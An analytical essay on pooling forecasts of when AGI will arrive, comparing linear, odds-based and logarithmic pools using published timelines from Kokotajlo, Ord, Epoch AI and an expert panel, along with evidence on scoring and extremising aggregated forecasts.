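Most forecasters publish only a median and perhaps a few other percentiles, and they define AGI differently. Anyone combining their forecasts has to estimate the rest of each probability distribution and decide whether the forecasts describe the same event.

### The forecasts and their definitions

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and now publish regular forecasts with the AI Futures Project. Their main milestone is an AI that at least matches the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half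 earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. An August update shortened their timelines slightly again.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In the August update, their colleague Brendan Halstead gave it a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

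Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that would be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He also reports, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is how much they think standard tests reveal about progress toward human-level AI. Erdil doesn't necessarily expect AI systems to improve more slowly on those tests.

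The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has the most detailed definition. AGI must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same results gives a different test, better than top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

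| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Other published dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo | January 2035 | |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil, as Ord reports | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | |
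| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Majority of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if before 2100 |

Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' predictions, also has a widely quoted AGI forecast. Ord reproduces a chart in which the site's average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

### Pooling Kokotajlo and Ord

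Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts are the best candidates for actual pooling, because *Broad Timelines* gives several points on each curve. Kokotajlo gives 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after, so his cumulative probability is 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. Ord gives 10% within three years, about 20% within five, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a hundred years.

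We can fill in the rest of Ord's curve by assuming that it follows a lognormal distribution between each pair of neighbouring points, with waits counted from March 2026 and his median placed in mid-2038. Asterisks mark the figures that depend on this assumption.

| Chance of arrival by | Kokotajlo | Ord | Linear pool | Date-by-date odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 9%* | 19%* | 17%* |
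| End of 2030 | 50% | 19%* | 35%* | 33%* |
| January 2033 | 63% | 29%* | 46%* | 46%* |
| January 2037 | 76% | 45%* | 61%* | 62%* |
| End of 2050 | about 90% | 67%* | 78%* | 81%* |

The two pools differ by at most about three percentage points at these dates. They have exactly the same median, around the end of 2033 (which requires interpolating Kokotajlo's curve too). The medians match for any two forecasters with equal weights, because the geometric mean of their odds is 1 to 1 only when one forecaster's odds are the inverse of the other's, which is also when their probabilities average 50%.

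Joining the points with straight lines instead moves the median to spring 2034, so the interpolation matters little for the median, but it matters more in the tail. If Kokotajlo's curve keeps its shape after 2050, the linear pool reaches 90% in about 2085. But he has said only that there is roughly a 10% chance of a date after 2050, and depending on how he spreads that 10%, the pool could reach 90% at any time from about 2075 to 2126.

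Averaging the dates needs no interpolation and gives a similar result. The midpoints are early 2028 for the 10% dates, late 2034 for the medians, and about 2088 for the 90% dates if Kokotajlo's is taken as 25 years away. The logarithmic pool of densities is harder to calculate from published forecasts because it needs the slope of each curve at every date, which a few percentiles don't determine.

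The choice of method matters much less for these two forecasters than for either stylised pair, because their median waiting times differ by a factor of only about 2.6 and both distributions are very wide. An update to one forecast can matter more than the method. If Kokotajlo's whole distribution moved a year and a half earlier, as his median did in April, the pooled median would move about eight months earlier.

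Ord suggests a linear pool of forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made in 2023. Each gave a distribution for the year when AI could replace 99% of 2023's fully remote jobs, and Ord says you could do a lot worse than a mixture of the three. This mixture has a clear advantage over the pool in the table because all three forecasters were answering the same question.

### Different events and different conditions

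Kokotajlo forecasts an AI capability, while Ord forecasts an effect of AI on the world. If laboratories and regulators take time to respond, a system could match every top expert before scientific progress doubles in speed. The pooled curve therefore doesn't forecast either event. Estimating the lag and shifting one of the forecasts would help, but because the lag is uncertain, the shifted curve should also be wider.

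Changing the milestone can shift a forecast by as much as the forecasters disagree. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland were about two years apart on the Automated Coder and about four years apart on matching top experts. Someone who pooled Kokotajlo's date for the harder milestone with Lifland's date for the easier one would see a gap of only a year.

An older survey gives a more extreme case. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a follow-up to a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. AGI there meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The same group gave a 3.8% chance by 2070 to "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak. These figures are badly out of date, since the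 superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed this spring had a median of 2047, assuming AGI before 2100. They still show that the probability can differ threefold depending on the definition.

The panel's question is also unusual because it asks whether more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the answers forecast a vote. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question like this, about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Suppose a panelist is sure that progress will be borderline and that a quarter of her colleagues will call it rapid. Her answer of 25% would describe how the votes split, and it would be a mistake to read it as a 25% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording of its report after this criticism, as the discussion under its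 *Introducing LEAP* records. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability of a majority, but a majority might recognise AGI late or never agree that it exists.

The AI Futures Project's August update says its forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Earlier documents implied that the forecasts were adjusted for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. So it isn't clear whether the Kokotajlo forecast pooled with Ord's allows for slowdowns.

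Converting a forecast of this type into an unconditional one requires two more numbers. If $s$ is the chance of a serious slowdown, then

$$F(t) = (1-s)\,F_{\text{fast}}(t) + s\,F_{\text{slow}}(t).$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if nothing slows progress, a 30% chance of a slowdown, and a 20% chance of AGI by that date if the slowdown happens. The unconditional probability is then 41%. Two people could agree on all the technical questions and still publish forecasts nine percentage points apart because only one included the chance of a political slowdown.

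### Allowing for AGI that never arrives

The panel's median of 2050 depends on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. Removing the condition means multiplying by 0.8. The 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%, the 50% chance by 2050 becomes 40%, and the 75% chance by 2065 becomes 60%. The unconditional median is where the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which interpolation places at about 2057. (This is approximate for another reason, since the panelist with the median probability needn't be the one with the median date.)

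Removing the condition moves the panel's median by about seven years, but it has a much smaller effect on a pool. If we combine the panel's forecast with Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast and ignore the condition, the linear pool's median is in spring 2038. If we remove the condition, the median is in mid-2039. Removing it multiplies the panel's conditional probability $F_2(t)$ by $1-q$, which lowers the pooled cumulative probability by $\tfrac12\,q\,F_2(t)$. In 2038, $F_2$ is only about 22%, so with $q$ at one fifth the reduction is 2.2 percentage points, and the pooled probability rises by that much in a little over a year.

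The pooled median is the same whether the missing 20% means AGI in 2150 or no AGI ever, but any positive chance of "never" makes the expected date infinite.

The effect is far larger when both forecasters have doubts. For the stylised pairs, the linear pool's median moves as follows.

| Chance of "never" | Broad pair, pooled median | Confident pair, pooled median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% from both forecasters | 10 years | 10 years |
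| 20% from the long-timeline forecaster only | 10.8 years | 10.3 years |
| 20% from both forecasters | 16.2 years | 17.9 years |

When both forecasters give "never" 20%, the pool reaches 50% only once their cumulative probabilities, conditional on AGI eventually arriving, add up to 125%. By the tenth year the short-timeline forecaster has already assigned most of her probability, so the rest has to come from the long-timeline forecaster, whose probability takes years to accumulate. In the confident pair, this moves the median out of the trough and almost to the second peak. If the average chance of "never" exceeded 50%, the pool would have no median date.

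Pooling conditional forecasts also changes the weights. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive and the other gives it 80%. The equal-weight pool gives "never" 10%. Given that AGI does arrive, the pooled distribution of dates is

$$\frac{0.5\,F_1(t)+0.4\,F_2(t)}{0.9},$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two conditional forecasts. The weights are now about 56% and 44%, because AGI's arrival is evidence for the forecaster who was sure of it. Averaging the conditional forecasts 50/50 gives the doubtful forecaster slightly too much influence.

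### Epoch's two pools

A 2020 mixture of AGI forecasts from users of the web forum LessWrong had a median of June 2047. The most informative case is a 2023 review by Epoch AI, which combined ten forecasts, using one method for explicit models and another for personal or group judgements.

Epoch took a weighted average of the probabilities from five models. The two with the most weight were Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, and a "semi-informative priors" model, which relies mainly on how long AI research has gone on without producing AGI. For five judgement-based forecasts, including Metaculus and the Samotsvety forecasting team, Epoch took the geometric mean of the odds at each date.

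| Epoch's result | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgements, date-by-date odds pool | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Epoch used a linear pool for the models because it treated them as rivals, with each model's weight representing the chance that its assumptions hold. For the judgement-based forecasts, Epoch reasoned that each forecaster had already considered everything they knew, so it followed what it took to be best practice for combining forecasters' information.

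The first argument fits the models only loosely. Strictly, it requires exactly one set of assumptions to be true, but Epoch set its weights by asking eight staff members how likely each model was to be essentially accurate and then rescaling the answers to total one. One of the five models forecasts when researchers will be able to emulate a whole human brain. Epoch suggests reading it as an upper bound on AGI's arrival date if other methods fail, which makes it more a fallback than an alternative to the other models.

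Nearly all of the 44-year gap between the medians comes from the forecasts rather than the pooling methods. Applying both methods to both groups, with Epoch's average weights and the 2050 probabilities it lists for each forecast, separates the two effects.

| Chance by 2050 | Linear pool | Date-by-date odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 29% | 24% |
| Five judgements | 57% | 57% |

Switching between linear and odds pooling changes the combined probability of AGI by five points for the model-based forecasts and hardly at all for the judgement-based ones. Replacing the models with the judgements changes it by about 30 points under either pooling method. The two models with the most weight give probabilities of 47% and 11% by 2050. Weighting those two equally gives 29% with the linear pool and 25% with the odds pool.

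Epoch says its aggregates are sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". For the chance of AGI by 2050, however, the weights matter more than the method. One staff member gave the biological anchors model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Their weights would produce linear pools of 41% and 16%. Equal weights for all five models would give 20%, partly because three of the five forecast AGI from broad historical patterns and all give it a low probability by 2050. The equal-weight result therefore depends on whether those three count as separate forecasts.

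Epoch's claim is more plausible for dates. Its linear pool of the models rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 2050 and 2100, so a five-point difference in probability moves the date of a percentile by about a decade. After 2100 the curve is even flatter, and it doesn't reach 90% until 3022.

The published 27% differs from the 29% in the table, presumably because Epoch pooled curves it had fitted to each forecast rather than the listed probabilities. It used a gamma distribution, another lopsided curve for waiting times, and warned that the result would misrepresent some people's beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, for example, had put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted its curve to the last two figures, and the curve gives 24% by 2030. That is consistent with "more than 10%" by 2036, but it is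 hard to believe Karnofsky had such a high probability in mind.

Fitting curves can also leave a forecast largely unchanged. Atkinson, who updated the review, fitted gamma curves to the individual Samotsvety forecasts and pooled them by their odds. The resulting median of 2043 was close to the team's own aggregate. Surveys of AI researchers require similar choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to one large survey gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst has to choose a curve for each person before choosing how to combine the curves.

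### What forecasting groups do now

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, usually reports the median of the experts' median forecasts. This stops a few extreme answers from dominating, but it ignores how uncertain each expert is. With only two forecasters, the result is the midpoint between their two median dates.

Medians are unsuitable for questions with several possible outcomes because they may not add up to 100%. In Mennen's example of three experts who each favour a different outcome, the median probability for every outcome is 25%, so the three add up to only 75%. For two questions of this kind, Murphy and colleagues instead report averages, a method called the linear pool, because averages keep the total at 100%.

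They also build pooled distributions that include both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement. The split was similar for the broad pair's linear pool, where 46% of the variation on the log scale came from disagreement.

If the institute followed its usual practice, the panel's AGI dates of 2039 and 2065 are the typical expert's own quartiles, and the range between them leaves out disagreement among the experts. If disagreement about AGI accounts for half of the variation, as it does on average across the panel's 2025 questions, a full pool of the experts' forecasts would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times the typical expert's.

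The AI Futures Project's August update combines three methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. The first extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the second extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the third extrapolates "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI. Each forecaster chooses weights for the three methods, and the model combines the resulting forecasts in a weighted mixture, which is a linear pool with unequal weights. The project does not combine its three forecasters' final distributions, which it publishes separately.

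The uplift method gets the most weight. A simple version uses Kokotajlo's median estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

All three methods produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident than the model. A linear pool of forecasts that agree is as wide as the forecasts themselves, never narrower, so he narrowed the forecast by hand. The agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the methods are, but the same few people guessed the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledge that they may have subconsciously leaned toward their existing views.

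Halstead adjusted in the opposite direction. He thought his model results for the Automated Coder were too confident, so he lowered the probability of its arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One of his reasons was that the model leaves out unknown factors. A mixture of three methods also doesn't account for a factor that all three omit.

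## Which way of combining forecasts has been more accurate?

Nobody can yet score a pooled AGI forecast, because AGI hasn't arrived. But researchers have compared pooling methods on thousands of other forecasts. Most of these tests used yes-or-no questions. Tests on whole probability distributions, which are closer to what a timeline forecaster produces, rely more on simulation.

### Two ways to score a forecast

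The Brier score is the quadratic rule for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The log score is the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed, so lower is again better. Always answering 50% scores 0.69. If a forecaster gives something a 1% chance and it happens, her Brier score is 0.98 and her log score is 4.6. At 0.1%, her Brier score would barely change, but her log score would rise to 6.9.

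### Geopolitics and Metaculus

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a method of combining forecasts in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts that more than 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical events. The method takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and then makes the result more extreme. It beat several widely used alternatives. Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds, reports that even without the second step, this mean did better than both the median and the ordinary average of the probabilities.

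Sevilla also cites an older experiment in which the two averages did about equally well. Eleven groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, giving individual probabilities between 5% and 95%. The two averages are similar in that range. In Sevilla's simulations, they typically differ by at most 3 percentage points when individual forecasts run from 10% to 90%, but by up to 18 points when the forecasts run from 0.7% to 99.2%.

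One of Sevilla's readers then compared the methods on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The reader scored each method twice, once counting all forecasters equally and once giving more weight to those who had updated recently.

| Method | Brier, weighted by recency | Log, weighted by recency | Brier, unweighted | Log, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
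| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds scores slightly better than the mean of probabilities in every column. In a slightly larger set of 899 questions, where the two averages had the same recency-weighted scores as here, 36% of the questions resolved "yes". Someone who answered 36% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.230. The mean of probabilities improves on that by 0.108 and the geometric mean of odds by 0.114, which is about 6% more. The analysis doesn't include margins of error.

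Weighting forecasts by recency improved accuracy more than the choice of average did. It lowered the Brier score by 0.014 to 0.016 for these two methods, while switching from one method to the other lowered it by 0.006 to 0.008. For someone pooling two AGI forecasts, checking that both are up to date is therefore probably more important than choosing how to average them.

The Metaculus data also include only probabilities from 1% to 99%. This excludes forecasts like the 0.06% in the confident pair, which lower the geometric mean the most and so make the methods differ most. Another reader suggested repeating the analysis on questions where forecasters disagreed widely, which would more closely resemble timeline disputes.

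### Pushing the pooled probability outward

The second step in Satopää's method, extremising, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. For example, a pooled probability of 70% is odds of 2.33 to 1. Raising those odds to the power 1.5 gives 3.56 to 1, or 78%.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give noise and missing information as the two reasons. If the evidence supports 97%, a forecaster can err upward by only 3 points but downward by much more, so averaging many noisy forecasts pulls the result toward 50%. Forecasters also hedge when they know they have only part of the evidence. If each has a different part, the group as a whole has more reason for confidence than any of its members.

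Mennen, who favours averaging probabilities, argued that averaging log-odds (which is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds) might have been more accurate in these tests only because the crowds were underconfident, since it gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities. Mennen predicted that it would lose its advantage if each average were extremised by its best possible amount.

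Sevilla tested this on Metaculus questions by trying powers from 1 to 3 and keeping the best one for each average. The Brier scores were the same, and log-odds averaging still had a slightly better log score. His recency-weighted results for the set of 899 questions show how small the difference is.

| Method | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
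| Mean of probabilities, extremised | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.111 | 0.350 |

Extremising both averages cuts the gap in log score from 0.022 to 0.005, so Mennen's explanation accounts for roughly three quarters of the advantage. On these questions, the choice between the two averages mattered less than whether the combined forecast was close enough to 0% or 100%.

But nobody knows in advance how much to extremise. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online essay, reports that the best power in Satopää's data was between 1.16 and 3.92. Powers in that range would turn a pooled 70% into something between 73% and 97%. Sevilla first suggested 2.5 as a rule of thumb. On the 847 Metaculus questions, that power slightly improved the geometric mean's Brier score but worsened its log score from 0.370 to 0.386, because the log score heavily penalised a few confident misses.

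The best power also changes over time. The reader who made the original comparison reported that, by Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. He pointed out that some correction will always look good in hindsight unless the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Sevilla thought the power that worked best on the last 100 questions was about 70% likely to help on the next 100 too. The reader then tested this rule on past questions, and its results over the last 200 or so were almost the same as those of the plain geometric mean.

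Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed pushing the forecast away from its baseline rather than from 50%. The baseline is what people would have believed before seeing their separate evidence. Sevilla tried this with a baseline of 36%, the share of Metaculus questions that resolved "yes", and got the best scores of any method he tested (0.106 Brier and 0.340 log). He admits this was partly cheating, because the 36% came from the answers.

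AGI has no such record from which to take a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether extremising raises or lowers the forecast. The broad pair's linear pool gives a 26.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Extremising away from a baseline of 50% with a power of 1.5 lowers this to 18%. With a baseline of 10%, the same power raises the 26.7% to 40%.

### Why averaging calibrated distributions makes them too wide

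You can test the calibration of whole distributions by finding the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance that an event would happen by the day it did happen, the outcome fell at her 30th percentile. Over many events, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so on a scale from 0 to 1 their variance is $1/12$.

The linear pool averages cumulative probabilities, so the outcome's percentile in the pool is the average of its percentiles in the two forecasts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. If both forecasters are calibrated and the correlation between their percentiles is $\rho$, then

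$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\tfrac12 Z_1+\tfrac12 Z_2\right)=\frac{1+\rho}{24}.$$

This variance equals $1/12$ only if the correlation $\rho$ is 1, meaning the two forecasts always agree. Otherwise the percentiles cluster near the middle, and outcomes land in the pool's tails less often than the pool implies. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance is a quarter less than $1/12$.

Gneiting and Ranjan use this argument to prove that a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is always too wide, for any number of forecasters and any positive weights. In 2010, they showed that for yes-or-no questions, the average of different calibrated probabilities is underconfident, in that it stays too close to how often such events happen overall, which need not be 50%. This supports extremising away from a baseline.

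Gneiting and Ranjan also prove that if every forecast is too wide, no choice of weights can make the linear pool narrow enough. But if the forecasts are too narrow, the width added by pooling may correct them. They think this helps explain why the linear pool has done so well in practice, since real forecasts are often too narrow.

### A test on waiting times

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) uses two forecasts based on different information to predict how many days will pass before the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway and nearby areas. This problem has the same mathematical form as an AGI timeline.

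In the researchers' simulations, the waiting time until the freeze is lognormal. Its logarithm is the sum of a fixed average, two yearly influences and unpredictable noise. Each of the two forecasters knows a different one of the influences. Both are calibrated, except in some runs where the researchers made one of them predict freezes too early. They scored each forecast by adding up, over 120 days, its Brier score for whether it had frozen by that day.

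They compared the linear pool with several other methods, including one they call Gaussian pooling, which converts each forecaster's cumulative probability into a point on the standard bell curve, averages the points and converts the result back. It can also shift and stretch the result to fit past data. Without those adjustments, an equal-weight Gaussian pool of either stylised pair gives the same lognormal as the logarithmic pool, with a median of 10 years.

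With 1,000 past years of data, Gaussian pooling gave calibrated forecasts and the linear pool's forecasts were too wide, as expected from the theorem. When the two forecasters were equally well informed, every method did far better than either forecaster alone, and the adjustable methods did best.

With only 20 years of past data, the adjustable methods' forecasts became too narrow, while the linear pool's were still too wide. Pooling still helped when the forecasters were equally well informed, but when one knew a lot more, every pooled forecast did worse than that forecaster's own.

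In the runs with equally informed forecasters, the equal-weight linear pool overstated the right spread by almost 30%. The pool had a standard deviation of about 0.63 on the log scale, but the actual errors around its centre had a standard deviation of only 0.49. The right spread was therefore smaller than that of either individual forecast, which was 0.57.

Whether a track record supports equal weights can depend on the formula used to combine the forecasts. Cunen and colleagues also used 19 years of data for the Swedish town of Torsby to choose weights for two real forecasts. The linear pool gave 49% of the weight to the older, longer-range forecast, while Gaussian pooling gave it 79%.

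### Choosing a method without outcomes

Epidemic forecasters often have to choose a method of combining forecasts before they can test it. A hospital may need to plan its beds before the outcome is known, and a forecast of what would happen under a certain policy can't be tested if nobody adopts the policy. In these cases, Howerton and colleagues recommend basing the choice on whether the forecasts are noisy estimates of one distribution or describe different possible futures.

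They also review a compromise called trimming, which drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each date and averages the rest. This narrows a linear pool that is too wide. If the forecasts are close together and overconfident, dropping the middle ones instead widens the pool. Neither method works with two forecasters, because there is no middle forecast to keep or drop.

### One event and two forecasters

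AGI will arrive at most once, so the outcome will provide little evidence about which method was better. If the linear pool of the broad pair were exactly right, its log score would be better than the logarithmic pool's by 0.12 on average, so a typical outcome would favour it by odds of only about 1.13 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take around 25 similar disputes, or about three like the confident pair's.

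Averaging also helps less when there are only two forecasters. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues analysed geopolitical forecasting tournaments and found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and make better use of the forecasters' information. A crowd of 78 can cancel most of its members' independent errors, but averaging two forecasts of equal quality reduces the typical size of such errors by only 29%. Averaging dates or probabilities cannot correct a bias that all the forecasters share, however many there are, such as one that comes from relying on the same misleading trend.

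The evidence that linear pools are too wide also depends on the forecasters being calibrated, and calibrated forecasters should rarely disagree by much. In Cunen's simulation with equally informed forecasters, the two would be as far apart as the broad pair, relative to their stated spreads, about 7% of the time, and as far apart as the confident pair about once in 4,000 years of forecasts. Two calibrated people who know different things could plausibly disagree as much as the broad pair, so the case for a narrower pool has some force there. For the confident pair, it is much more likely that at least one forecaster is overconfident, and the linear pool's extra width may then make it more accurate.

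## Should the compromise be wider, or only have a different median?

If both forecasters in the broad pair adopt the linear pool, their medians move to 10 years. The short-timeline forecaster's 80% interval widens from 13 years to 57, while the long-timeline forecaster's narrows from 83 years to 57. The compromise therefore makes the short-timeline forecaster less certain about the year and the long-timeline forecaster more certain.

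### Wider than which forecast?

The result changes if we measure an interval's width by dividing its later end by its earlier end. The broad pair's two forecasts are then equally wide, and the linear pool is wider than both.

| 80% interval | Broad pair, length in years | Broad pair, later end ÷ earlier end | Confident pair, length in years | Confident pair, later end ÷ earlier end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
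| Short-timeline forecaster | 13 | 13 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Long-timeline forecaster | 83 | 13 | 34 | 3.6 |
| Linear pool | 57 | 35 | 35 | 14.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 33 | 13 | 14 | 3.6 |

The logarithmic pool changes the median but not the ratio, so we can use it to separate the two effects. Moving the short-timeline forecaster's median from 4 years to 10 lengthens her interval by 20 years, even if she is as unsure as before about the order of magnitude. The linear pool adds another 24 years. For the long-timeline forecaster, the earlier median removes 50 years and the linear pool adds 24 back. Ratios are the better scale for judging whether a compromise is more uncertain than its sources, because changing the median alone doesn't affect them.

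The widening is also one-sided. Linear pooling raises the short-timeline forecaster's probability that AGI will take more than 14.4 years from 10% to 40%, but lowers her probability of AGI within 1.1 years from 10% to 5%. The long-timeline forecaster ends up with much more probability on early dates and less on very late ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, who gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, describes a milder version of the same change. Taking other experts' views into account makes his distribution a bit wider and its median a bit later, though he doesn't think it makes much difference. He adds that deference also raises his probability of very short timelines. Pooling with one person whose dates are all later can't do that, so some of the people he defers to must expect AGI even sooner than he does.

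### Ord's case for a broad forecast

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that you should hold a broad distribution when experts persistently disagree. To hold a narrow one, you would have to think that your peers hardly ever see things more clearly than you do, when in fact they do half the time. He adds that many of them come from other fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge.

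The literal reading of "half the time" leads to the linear pool. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the long-timeline forecaster in the confident pair has the right model. If she does, AGI has a 50% chance of taking more than 25 years, so the compromise should give that outcome at least 25%. The linear pool gives it 25.0% and the logarithmic pool 3.3%.

But someone can see more clearly than you without their forecast being right and yours simply wrong. Two equally good thermometers are each closer to the truth half the time, and the best guess is still somewhere between their readings. Ord's premise rules out ignoring your peer, but it doesn't by itself require a compromise wider than both forecasts. His remark about different fields even suggests a narrower one, since people with separate evidence could become more certain by combining it.

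Ord's other reason is that the experts' own forecasts are broad. Epoch AI published a collection of leading estimates in 2023, and every curve in it has an 80% interval of at least 50 years. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced combined forecasts with intervals running from years to centuries. These forecasts are good evidence that a compromise between such people should be broad, though the compromise would be broad even if they all agreed.

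The argument is strongest against narrow forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Someone who held that view and considered Ord a peer would have to widen their forecast a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is already broad, so he would have to widen it much less.

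### Why two forecasts can justify a narrower one

A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug. An equally qualified colleague, working separately, is 96% sure of the same dose. The doctor should become more confident because her colleague agrees with her, but averaging would lower her confidence slightly. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) take this example from David Christensen in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. They use the term synergy for cases where the combined probability falls outside the range of the original ones.

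Their rule multiplies the probabilities. If two peers give a claim probabilities $p$ and $q$, both should move to

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

Under this rule, two people who are each 80% sure that Horse A won a race would both become 94% sure after sharing their probabilities. The rule counts as a form of equal weight because it would give the same answer if the two people swapped probabilities. Easwaran and colleagues think this symmetry is the essence of the equal weight view, and that philosophers have been wrong to treat straight averaging as the only way to satisfy it.

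For whole forecasts, we multiply the densities at each date and rescale. If we treat the forecasters as having started with a flat distribution over the logarithm of the waiting time, the broad pair's product is a lognormal with a median of 10 years and $\sigma = 1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. Its 80% interval runs from 4.0 to 25 years, almost exactly from one forecaster's median to the other's. The later end is 6 times the earlier one, compared with 13 times for each forecaster alone. At ten years, each forecaster's density is 2.6% per year and the product's is 5.6%. (Even so, the short-timeline forecaster's interval grows from 13 years to 21, because her median has moved so far.)

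This narrowing requires the two forecasters to have entirely separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates why with medical tests. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a positive test is ten times as likely for someone who has it, so one positive result raises the chance to about 1%. A second positive result would raise it to about 9% if the tests were independent. If the second test repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance should stay at about 1%.

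Shared background knowledge causes a similar problem. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time, planning a Saturday at the beach. If two of them say 80% because they know the climate, multiplying their odds gives 94%, though neither has learned anything about that particular Saturday. Dividing out the shared starting point makes it count only once. If both AGI forecasters had begun with a very vague lognormal, with a median of 20 years and $\sigma = 2$, this correction would change the interval from 4.0–25 years to 3.4–24. The correction matters more when the forecasters began with firmer shared views.

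The logarithmic pool is at the far end of this scale. When two peers are not fully independent, Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising their probabilities to a power below 1 before multiplying. In one of their examples, you are 80% sure of something and consult two people who have already talked to each other and settled on 69%. If you treated them as independent, you would become 95% sure. Because they have coordinated perfectly, they should count as one person, so each gets a power of one half and you become 90% sure. The logarithmic pool applies the same power of one half to each density, so it is the right formula for an outside observer whose two sources carry only as much information as one.

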